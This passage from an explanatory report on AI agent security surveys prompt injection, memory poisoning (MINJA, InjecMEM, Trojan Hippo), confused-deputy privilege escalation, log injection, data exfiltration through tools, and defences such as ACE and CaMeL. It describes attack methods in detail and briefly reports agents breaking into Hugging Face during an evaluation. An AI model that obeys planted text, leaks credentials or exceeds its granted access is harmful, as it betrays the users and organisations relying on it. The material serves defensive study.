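The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The choice of model therefore greatly affects an agent's security.

Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tool use, the category closest to the operations agent. The tests ran without Anthropic's special protections against injection, but its general safety filters were on and passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This handoff doesn't seem to explain the low rates, because attacks succeeded about as rarely against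 Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5.1.

Attackers who prepare for a particular model may do better. Anthropic notes that models usually score worse if the competitors attacked them directly, and the published comparison leaves those models out. But the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of only 0.41% in coding for attacks that adapt to Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario.

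The benchmark also doesn't cover the doctored wiki page. An agent that reads a password because a page lists that as a repair step hasn't yet leaked or destroyed anything, so the run wouldn't count as a successful attack. A model may reliably refuse to send files to a stranger and still accept a false statement about how a billing job works.

### How small chances add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability `p`, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in `k` attempts is:

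```
P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

One attempt fails with probability `1 − p`, so all `k` fail with probability `(1 − p)^k`. In every other case, at least one succeeds. For Claude Fable 5, with a rate of 0.6% per attempt and 15 attempts, this gives:

```
P(15) = 1 − (1 − 0.006)^15
      = 1 − 0.994^15
      = 1 − 0.914
      = 0.086, or 8.6%
```

The measured rate was 6.5%. The attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed.

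Suppose that 88% of scenarios were immune and that each attempt on the other 12% had a 5% chance of succeeding. The average success rate for a single attempt would still be 0.6% (12% of 5%), but the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be `0.12 × (1 − 0.95^15)`, or 6.4%, which is very close to the measured figure. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that most scenarios are immune, but it shows how the formula can overestimate the risk.

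Assuming that attempts are independent can cause a much larger error when the success rate is high. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model worked through a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt and be almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

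Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the user's mail. If the average success rate is 0.1%, as it was for a single attempt on Fable 5.1, the attacker can expect one success. If the agents' responses were independent, the chance of at least one success would be `1 − 0.999^1000`, or 63%. But many of the agents may run the same model and read the email in similar contexts, so their responses will tend to be alike, and the email may fail in every inbox or succeed in many at once.

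## How does poisoned memory steer later tasks?

An attacker who gets text into an agent's memory may need to succeed only once, because the agent can reload that text into its context for months. The agent also writes to its own memory, so an outsider's false claim can later appear as the agent's own note.

### The life of a poisoned entry

In the last wiki attack, the doctored page listed the database password as a requirement for repairing an export timeout, so the operations agent fetched it. Suppose the agent also saves a note after each repair, and a month later another engineer reports a different fault:

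```
1 March   the agent reads the doctored page, fetches the password
          and repairs the job
          it saves a note: "Billing repairs: get the current database
          password first, then change the settings."
8 March   an editor notices the false claim and corrects the wiki
1 April   new ticket: the billing report prints dates in the wrong format
          the note comes back from memory
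          read_ticket, read_secret, edit_config, send_message
```

Changing a date format doesn't require a password. The agent calls `read_secret` only because of the note. The note is in its context from the start (in `m_0`), so it can influence every action. The agent also skips the wiki search, although the wiki is now correct.

The operations agent's simple loop puts all its memory into the context, but an agent with thousands of notes has to select a few. Many systems convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the new request. An attacker therefore wants an entry that resembles future requests, such as a note about "billing repairs", which resembles almost any ticket about billing.

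The April task may also produce a note recording that the agent fetched the password, changed the date format and solved the problem. Deleting the March note would then leave the April note in place.

### Why a review of the conversation misses it

Someone who reviews the April conversation sees an honest request, an honest ticket and a note in the agent's own words. The March conversation contains the doctored page, but that repair worked and no data left the company. To find the cause, the reviewer needs both conversations and a record that links the note to the page, which no longer contains the false claim. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that the agent may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

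A run-time check can fail for the same reason. If a monitor labels wiki text as untrusted in March, that label won't carry over to the note in April unless the system stored the label with the note. Static analysis can't reveal the note either, because the note didn't exist when the analyst read the code.

Summaries carry the same risk, even within a single long task. When an agent compresses its history, "a wiki page says the repair needs a password" may become "the repair needs a password". The summary omits the source, and a filter that looks for the attacker's wording may find nothing. A subagent's report can mislead a lead agent in the same way.

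OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its top ten for agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, describes attackers who plant false knowledge or trigger risky behaviour across sessions or agents. The category covers the current context and long-term stores, which include summaries, retrieved documents and outputs that an agent saves for its next steps.

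OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a memory poisoning attack that Cisco researchers demonstrated on Claude Code. A developer copied a malicious project and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages. The installation planted text in the agent's persistent memory and in settings that apply to every project. Claude Code included this memory in its system prompt, so the text could influence other projects even after the computer restarted. Anthropic blocked this method in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt.

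### MINJA: planting entries by asking questions

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory for other users. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker can only send requests and read the replies. The main assumption is that all users share one memory, from which the agent retrieves similar past cases as examples.

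The attacker wants the agent to substitute one thing for another. For example, the attacker asks a medical agent about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under patient B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the case in memory. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the false claim each time. The agent keeps making the substitution because it can imitate its own earlier cases. Eventually, memory contains a normal-looking question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these cases and may copy their reasoning.

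The researchers tested three agents. EHRAgent writes code to look up medical records, RAP shops on a simulated website, and a third, which they built themselves, answers multiple-choice questions. In each of six set-ups, they used nine pairs of terms and tested each pair with 30 later requests, or ten for the question-answering agent.

| Agent and substitution | Model | Entries planted | Later requests affected |
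|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent: one patient for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent: one medicine for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP: one product for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP: one product for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering: a wrong answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering: a wrong answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, the agent produced the false reasoning that the attacker wanted in memory for 98.2% of attack requests. That reasoning then appeared in the agent's responses to 76.8% of other users' requests containing the targeted term. Requests without the term were mostly unaffected, except that the question-answering agent's performance on them fell by ten percentage points.

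The attacker sent a large share of the requests, at least 23% for the medical and shopping agents, where the researchers mixed 15 attack requests with 50 harmless ones. When they increased the harmless requests from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but success rates stayed above 80% in the other two set-ups they tested. A busy service could therefore be much harder to poison, at least for some tasks. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites a January 2026 paper on medical-record agents, which described MINJA's test conditions as idealised.

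### InjecMEM: one message and a whole topic

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants an agent to give a chosen reply whenever someone later asks about a broad topic, such as health. The attacker interacts with the agent only once and can't read or edit its memory, but has full access to the language model's internals, as anyone does with a model whose weights are public.

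Most of the tests used MemoryOS, a memory system that stores each request together with its reply. It keeps recent entries in the context and sorts older ones into groups by topic, using this score:

```
score = λ × meaning + (1 − λ) × keywords
```

Here `meaning` measures how similar an entry is to a group's summary, `keywords` measures how many keywords they share, and `λ`, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each. An entry joins every group where its score is high enough. When a new request arrives, the system uses the same kind of score to find the closest groups, then selects the most similar entries in them.

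The planted message has two parts. The first is full of words that people use when they ask about the topic, so MemoryOS files the message under that topic. The second is a short string that a computer search has optimised to produce the reply the attacker wants. The search tries the string at different positions in many sample prompts, because the attacker can't predict what other memories will surround it.

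Tian and colleagues tested 19 topics, with about 50 questions per topic and ten repetitions. They measured how often the system retrieved the planted entry, and how often the model then gave the chosen reply. Multiplying these gives the overall success rate:

```
P(retrieved and reply) = P(retrieved) × P(reply, given retrieved)
                       = 0.465 × 0.766
                       = 0.356, or 35.6%
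```

On MemGPT, another memory system, the corresponding rates were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%. The researchers reused the string they had made for MemoryOS, which may partly explain the lower rates.

MemoryOS retrieved the planted entry less often as the memory grew. The retrieval rate was 61.4% for the first questions on the topic, but only 35.4% over the first 50. When an ordinary paragraph about the topic replaced the keyword-heavy text, the rate fell more sharply, from 58.1% to 8.8%.

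The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old. Whether the string worked also depended heavily on the model. A string made for Qwen2.5-7B never worked on the 3B or 14B versions, although one made jointly for the 1.5B and 7B versions succeeded in 36.8% of retrievals on the 1.5B and 64.2% on the 7B. Another, made for Qwen and Mistral models, never worked on Llama. The attack is therefore less of a threat to agents whose model the attacker can't identify or obtain.

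Tian and colleagues also note that InjecMEM mainly suits systems that store the original text. Summarising the text could destroy the optimised string. Summarising would probably work less well against a plain false claim like the one in the operations agent's note, since the claim can survive rewording.

### Retrieval, reasoning and action

MINJA's 76.8% rate covers all later requests about the targeted term, while InjecMEM's 76.6% covers only requests for which the system retrieved the planted entry. InjecMEM's 35.6% is therefore a closer comparison with MINJA's rate, although MINJA's attacker planted many entries about one term and InjecMEM's planted one entry about a whole topic.

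| What happened | MINJA | InjecMEM on MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieved the entry for a later request | Not reported separately | 46.5% |
| The agent's response changed as the attacker wanted | 76.8% | 35.6% |
| The agent took a harmful action with a tool | Not measured separately | Not measured |

A retrieved entry does no harm if the model ignores it, and even a changed response may not lead to a harmful action. MINJA comes closer to measuring action, because its agents use their reasoning to query databases and choose products, but it counted a response as a success if the response contained the false reasoning. In InjecMEM, the chosen reply was an insult and a refusal to answer, so the test shows control over what the model writes but not over its use of tools.

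*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single hostile email plants an entry in the agent's long-term memory. The entry stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as money or health, and then makes the agent send private data to the attacker.

### A constructed scenario and real attempts

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a threat model, or analysis of how an attack could work. It describes a hypothetical travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

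Faizan's article calls its example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario", although Forcepoint advertises the work under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory". The accompanying program contains no language model. It uses fixed search patterns to copy phrases from the page and repeats them when asked about travel, so the attack is certain to succeed. The program illustrates the sequence of events but provides no evidence that a real assistant would save the claim or act on it.

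Microsoft (2026) found attempts to poison assistants' memory in real use. Over 60 days, it examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional entries in memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in industries including finance, health and law. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software lets website owners add such buttons without writing the prompts themselves.

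All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminal groups. Microsoft counted attempts, not how often they changed a recommendation, and reports that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence what assistants remember, but it doesn't show that anyone is using memory to steer agents towards passwords or payments. The evidence for those attacks comes mainly from researchers' demonstrations.

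### Defences for memory

Several proposed defences record where each memory entry came from. Faizan suggests storing each entry's source, date and risk score, and whether the user confirmed it. The score rises if, for example, the text contains "from now on", introduces an unfamiliar contact or contradicts an existing entry. The system can then reject a risky entry or ask the user about it.

A record of each note's source would have let the editor who corrected the wiki find and delete every note the operations agent had taken from the doctored page. The risk score might not have helped, because Faizan treats company wikis as low-risk sources and the note contains no new contact or phrase such as "from now on". The scoring rules in Forcepoint's demonstration can also block harmless entries. A note that a user "prefers an aisle seat when booking" would score 50, enough for rejection, because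 it is unconfirmed and contains the word "booking".

Source labels can also be wrong. The links Microsoft found put the planted text into the user's own prompt, so a simple label would identify the user as the text's source.

Other tools help operators undo damage. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes free software of that name, which records the type of source and saves snapshots that operators can restore. Its developer selected the 40 test attacks by hand, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers who adapt. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends keeping a permanent version history and checking for tampering each time the agent reads its memory. The check wouldn't catch the March note, because nobody altered it after the agent wrote it.

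Expiry limits how long an entry can do harm. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends making stored memory inaccessible once the agent no longer needs it. A 30-day limit would have removed the March note just before the April ticket, but it would also remove a useful note about month-end exports before the next month-end. Dong and colleagues argue that expiry does little against MINJA, because an attacker can plant new entries shortly before the victim's request, but they didn't test this.

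Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA's basic route, which depends on a shared memory. AWS recommends this separation, limiting each user or agent to the parts of memory its task requires. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over another user's account, though they didn't measure how much separation helps. Separation also doesn't stop a hostile email from poisoning the recipient's memory.

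Filters are the only memory defence that the two attack studies measured. Tian and colleagues checked each entry after retrieval, before it reached the model:

| Filter | Planted entry reached the model | Attack succeeded overall | Harmless entries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Small language model as judge | 36.2% | 27.3% | 0.65% |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 39.1% | 29.8% | 0% |
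| Meta's PromptGuard | 35.2% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Block text that a model finds improbable | 0% | 0% | 71.8% |

The best of the usable filters reduced successful attacks by only a quarter. The remaining filter stopped every attack but also blocked most of the harmless entries. The judge had only half a billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

Dong and colleagues used a much larger model, GPT-4o, to check requests for signs of MINJA. With instructions tailored to the medical attacks, it flagged 261 of 270 attack requests to the medical agent, but none of the 225 to the other two agents. With more general instructions, it flagged 244 of the attack requests to the medical agent and 82 of those to the other two, but also 34 of 50 harmless requests in one of the medical set-ups.

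Faizan also suggests rechecking entries when the agent retrieves them. In April, the operations agent could have compared its note with the current wiki page and found that a billing repair doesn't normally need the password. That check would have worked only because an editor had already corrected the page.

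## How does a steered plan reach a sensitive system?

The operations agent has access to the credential store because some repairs need a password. Editing the wiki doesn't give an attacker that access. But when the doctored page listed a credential as part of the repair, the agent called `read_secret` with its own permissions, and the store returned the password as it would for a legitimate repair.

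Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker gets it to use permissions that the attacker lacks. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

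Hardy points out that the code for saving the output was correct when it was written. It became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. A reviewer who read only the code couldn't have found the flaw, because the code's safety depended on the compiler's permissions. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which it was using for which file. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have needed a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one.

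The operations agent also combines the company's authority with the engineer's, but an attacker can influence it much more. The Tymshare user could change only a file name, while text in an agent's context can change which tools it calls, in what order and with what inputs. An attacker can also do this by editing a wiki page, without ever using the agent, whereas the Tymshare user had to run the compiler. According to *From Thinker to Society* (2026), the worst result of such attacks is implicit privilege escalation, in which the attacker gets the effect of permissions that nobody granted them.

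### From a text to a privileged action

Several conditions must hold before a planted text can do harm:

| Stage | What must be true | In the wiki attack |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The attacker can put text somewhere the agent may read | The attacker has an employee's editing rights |
| Reading | The agent opens that text during a task | A search for export timeouts returns the page |
| Adoption | The model treats the text as an instruction or a fact | The agent adds "get the password" to the repair |
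| Permission | The agent has a tool that reaches the sensitive system, and the system accepts its credentials | The agent has `read_secret` |
| No refusal | No rule or person blocks the call | None of the four rules forbids reading a secret |
| Harm | The action does damage by itself, or its result reaches the attacker | Not yet: the password is still inside the company |

The attack fails if any of these conditions is false, but some are easier to rule out than others. A well-trained model might adopt planted text only once in a thousand readings, but an attacker can keep trying. If the agent has no tool that reaches the credential store, directly or indirectly, repeated attempts won't get the password through the agent.

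Outsiders can often meet the first condition, as with the customer names in the billing log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that cloud storage logs also contain file names and browser descriptions exactly as the requester supplied them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage servers, assumes that an attacker whose injection succeeds controls every later tool call and its inputs. This assumption is pessimistic for the best current models, but it lets a designer use the agent's permissions to work out the worst possible damage without predicting what the model will do.

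### False entries in the logs

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) tests this kind of attack on agents that resemble the operations agent. AIOps is short for "AI for IT operations". The attacker has no account and knows only what the company's public website reveals. The attack works only if the company uses such an agent and at least one record the agent might read includes something a visitor sent.

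Websites usually record failed requests in detail so that engineers can fix the problem. The researchers' program therefore sends many faulty requests with the planted text in various fields, for example as the name of a user who doesn't exist. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. The errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent. In the main tests, the alert went off when the site returned more than 100 errors within a minute.

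The planted text gives a false cause for the errors and a repair to match. For example, it might attribute the errors to an outdated web server and recommend an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controls. The experiment tested three harmful repairs on three test applications, with two agent designs and two models. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times, for 180 runs.

The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of runs (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). None of ten standard injection commands worked in place of the false diagnosis, even in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. In more than half of those runs, the agent identified the text as hostile. Like the false diagnosis, the doctored wiki page relies on a false fact instead of a command.

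Both models are old, and newer ones might notice that a username shouldn't contain repair advice. The 90% rate also counts every run in which the agent proposed the harmful repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. At companies where engineers approve repairs, they could still reject it. However, the agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server.

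The researchers then replaced visitors' text in the logs with placeholders like "User#12" before the agent read it, and every attack failed. This works because logs have predictable formats, and an agent rarely needs a visitor's exact words to repair a fault. Replacing text would be much harder in a wiki, where the agent needs the text that an attacker might have changed.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks and computer systems. It finds fairly strong evidence that agents can retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence about agents that change settings or act without approval. According to Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, the survey recommends that agents that rely on tickets and runbooks (written repair procedures) have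 a gate that decides whether to apply the changes the model drafts.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

In the wiki attack, the agent has read the password, but the attacker still has to get it out of the company. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three features:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker may have written
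- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data.

The operations agent can read passwords, takes in text from tickets, logs and wiki pages, and can send messages. The developers' rules limit those messages to staff and forbid passwords in them, but they don't cover other ways of sending data out. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) gives the example of a tool that loads images from the web. The agent can put stolen data into an image's address, and whoever runs the server at that address can read it.

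Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft on several real products. Willison describes a case involving GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents work with projects on the site. *Agentic AI and Security* describes another involving Jira, a program for tracking work. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison also reports an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool.

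| Product | Where the attacker wrote | What the agent reached | Access it used | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's server | An issue in a public project | Private projects | The user's GitHub access | A pull request (a proposed change to code) |
| Jira | A support ticket that Jira imported automatically | Login tokens, which let their holder act as a logged-in user | The assistant's access to the user's data, and its right to comment on tickets | A comment that the public could read |
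| Antigravity | A web guide with instructions in tiny type | Credentials and code in the user's workspace | The agent's access to the workspace | A browser agent that visited the attacker's site |

None of these attackers needed the victim's password or direct access to the private data. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible on real products, but not how often they would succeed.

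Willison wrote in June 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the similar flaws he had listed, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This makes theft harder, but the agent may still follow the attacker's text, so the attacker can look for another route. Users can also recreate the problem by combining tools from different vendors, and no single vendor can fix that.

Narrower permissions would limit the damage even if the agent followed the planted text. In the GitHub case, the agent couldn't have read the private projects if its access had covered only the public one. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends such limits and suggests splitting work into stages so that no stage has all three features. An agent could research a fault on the web without access to private files, and a person could check its notes before another agent used them to repair the code.

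### Harms that don't involve stealing data

Willison's combination describes the risk of data theft. Attackers can do other kinds of damage through an agent that can't read private data or send anything out:

| Harm | Must the agent read private data? | Must it be able to send data out? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a password to the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting logs | No | No |
| Approving a false payment | No | No |
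| Installing unsafe software from inside the company | No | No |
| Redirecting the billing export | No | No, the billing job sends the data |
| Refusing to repair anything | No | No |

The Tymshare compiler destroyed the billing records without revealing them to anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar danger in an agent that can write almost anywhere on a company's computers so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the IT group authorized to do this. The harmful instruction is in the request itself, so even an agent that never read outside text would be vulnerable.

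An attacker can also cause a false payment without stealing any secret information. If an agent has permission to pay invoices, the attacker may only need it to accept the wrong account number. The payment tool does contact another system, but to send money rather than stolen information.

Help Net Security describes retrieval jamming, in which an attacker floods a company's knowledge base with documents that make the agent refuse to continue. The attack needs no privileged tool, and the delay could itself do a lot of damage during a serious fault.

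Removing one of Willison's three features is therefore a good defence against data theft, but developers also have to ask what damage each tool could do on its own.

### A tool that collects the context

Sometimes the tool call itself leaks the data. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious tools that get an agent to copy its context into their inputs. The user must first install the tool, perhaps from a public marketplace. The agent then has to choose it for a task and include the context in the call. Finally, the tool's code has to send that input to the attacker, unless the tool runs on the attacker's server and the input arrives there directly.

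The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write names and descriptions for these tools. They used 800 simulated users, each with a request, a conversation history and a set of legitimate tools. During training, each proposed description received a score:

```
score = 0            if the agent didn't choose the tool
score = 1 + match    if the agent chose the tool
```

For requests and conversations, `match` depends on both how closely the tool's input reproduces the words of the context and how similar the two are in length. It is near 1 if the agent copies the full context and adds nothing. The model therefore learned to write descriptions that made agents choose the tool and give it as much of the context as possible. The descriptions presented the tool as a normal first step and the context as information the tool needed to work correctly.

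The researchers then tested the tools on 200 new simulated users:

| Information the attacker wanted | Agent chose the malicious tool | What leaked when it did |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 92% | Almost the exact text (similarity 0.99 out of 1) |
| Conversation history | 89% | Most of the text (similarity 0.85) |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 65% of the tools' names |

The agents in this test used the same model as those in training. Agents using six other models, including GPT-5.1, chose the malicious tool in 56–85% of cases. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose it in 22 of 100 cases. Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, while the simulated users in training had only three to five legitimate ones, so the lower rate may not be entirely due to the model. That rate is still high for an attack that might run on every task after a single installation.

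Four detectors missed 97–100% of the malicious tools, whose descriptions sounded like ordinary documentation. One of them, MCPScan, can also analyse a tool's code, but the evaluation covered only its check of descriptions, because the test tools' code was harmless. Static analysis of that code would have found nothing wrong, even though the tools' descriptions made the agent leak its context.

If the operations agent called such a tool after `read_secret`, it might include the password in the input along with the rest of its history. The developers' ban on passwords in messages doesn't cover the inputs of other tools. But the conversations in the experiment were invented and fairly ordinary, so the results don't show how readily a model would pass on a password.

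### What six cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on agents. It includes several invented scenarios in which excessive permissions turn a small compromise into a serious one.

In one scenario, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. The company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its decisions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and exploits the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy. In the logs, the attack looks like a trusted agent taking permitted actions, so investigators may take longer to notice it.

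In the other scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored approvals, so it can use sensitive account functions that should require a new check for each request. Poor separation between systems also lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

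The agencies warn that a permission granted at start-up may no longer be appropriate when the agent uses it. They recommend checking permissions at every privileged call. In the support scenario, this could prevent the agent from using an outdated approval, but it wouldn't stop the wiki attack, because the operations agent still has permission to read the password. Like Tymshare's operating system, the credential store checks which program is making the request but not who influenced it.

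The guidance also says organisations should use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The operations agent can change live billing jobs and read passwords, so it doesn't meet this standard. Following the advice strictly would rule out many useful repairs. The agencies argue that organisations should accept such limits until security methods and standards improve, because agents may behave unexpectedly. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that unforeseen plans can reach outside systems even when nobody has poisoned the context.

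A task that looks low-risk can still be dangerous if the agent has powerful tools. The April ticket about date formats was minor, but the agent had access to the credential store and used it because of a false note. The company could give such tickets to an agent without `read_secret` or `edit_config`. That agent would find the fault and suggest a repair. An engineer would have to make even simple changes by hand, but a false note could no longer get the agent to open the credential store.

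## Can a plan be fixed and checked before untrusted text is read?

Taking `read_secret` away from the operations agent protects the credential store, but the agent then can't repair a job whose password has expired. Some designs let the agent keep its tools but fix the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. A model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request and other trusted text. Ordinary software checks the program and then runs it, and text that arrives later can't add steps. Static analysis works on these plans much as it does on the invoice website, so the claim that agent plans "cannot be statically analysed" is false for these agents.

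### ACE: planning before looking at the tools

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents that use third-party tools, which the paper calls apps. It assumes that the user has installed at least one malicious app, and that the attacker controls that app's code, its description and everything it returns.

IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, runs each app separately but lets its planner read the apps' descriptions. In one attack on it, a user wanted the fare between two streets and had two taxi apps, the legitimate MetroHail and the malicious QuickRide. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave MetroHail out, and the planner followed it. In another attack, QuickRide's output made the agent report an inflated fare for MetroHail.

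ACE begins with an abstract plan. A model reads the user's request and, optionally, a trusted note about the agent's surroundings, but nothing about the installed apps. It invents the apps it would like to have, giving each a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output. It then writes a program that uses them:

```
fare_1 = MetroHailFareCalculator("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")
fare_2 = QuickRideFareCalculator("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")
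display(fare_1, fare_2)
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python that allows branches and loops but leaves out features that would make analysis difficult, such as breaking out of a loop early.

Next, ACE looks for an installed app to fill each invented role. It discards apps with unrelated descriptions, and a model judges each remaining pairing of role and app separately. QuickRide's description can therefore affect whether QuickRide gets a role, but not whether MetroHail does. The result is a concrete plan, which names the real apps. A static checker examines where information can travel in this plan and rejects the plan if it breaks the user's rules.

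Finally, ACE runs the plan with each app in its own container, an isolated environment with only the permissions that app needs. A coordinating program passes data between apps as the plan specifies and checks the data's type. In the fare test, QuickRide returned an instruction where the plan expected a number, so the user saw MetroHail's fare and an error for QuickRide, but the check would have accepted a false fare if it was a number.

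### How ACE checks the flow of information

ACE uses information-flow control, which labels data by trust or secrecy and blocks actions that would break the permitted flows. Each piece of data carries a set of labels, such as "financial" or "medical". Each app has a clearance, the set of labels on data it may receive. For every call in the plan, the checker tests this condition:

```
labels(x1) ∪ labels(x2) ∪ ... ∪ labels(xn) ⊆ clearance(app)
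```

Here `x1` to `xn` are the inputs, `∪` combines their labels into one set, and `⊆` means that the app's clearance must include every label in that set. If a plan loads bank details labelled "financial" and passes them to an email app cleared only for "personal" data, the condition fails and ACE rejects the plan. The checker also gives an app's output all the labels in the app's clearance, because the app may have used anything it was cleared to see.

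Information can leak without anyone copying it. Consider this fragment:

```
b = "1"
if secret starts with "0":
    b = "0"
```

Anyone who reads `b` learns whether the secret starts with a zero, even though nothing copies the secret into `b`. ACE therefore adds the condition's labels to every value that the branch may change. It repeats the analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing, because a secret may reach one more variable on each pass.

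If the plan fails the check, ACE tries other installed apps in the same roles, and stops with an error if no combination passes. The check covers every path through the plan, so it over-approximates, as analysers of ordinary code do. But Li and colleagues don't formally guarantee that it catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complicated for them to prove it. They suggest that a purpose-built language could support such a proof.

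### ACE in tests

On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, ACE never ran the attacker's app. It used the app the task required in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. These figures overstate its usefulness somewhat, because the benchmark's apps are crude simulations and the scoring doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct.

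A second benchmark, LangChain's Tool Usage, does check answers. Its tasks include typing words one letter at a time and answering questions from a small database. With GPT-4.1, ACE got the right result in 80–95% of cases, depending on the type of task, and took an average of 12 to 21 seconds per request.

In 2,000 trials on ASB, the attacker's app ran three times. In one of these, the plan needed a tool for analysing market data, and the attacker's `MarketAnalysisTool` matched. The researchers don't count the three cases as security failures, because the choice was reasonable and the planted instructions didn't influence it. But an attacker who wants an app to be chosen would write its description to match a likely plan. ACE's remaining protection is then the clearance, which limits what data the app receives but doesn't ensure that its results are true.

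### CaMeL's planner and reader

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two language models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026), one model, the planner, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program. The other, the reader, has no tools and does jobs such as summarising an email or finding a date in it. The reader's answers go into the program's variables, and the planner never sees them.

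Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planted line in the notes can affect what the reader puts in the summary, but it can't make the agent send a second message, because the program contains only one call that sends anything.

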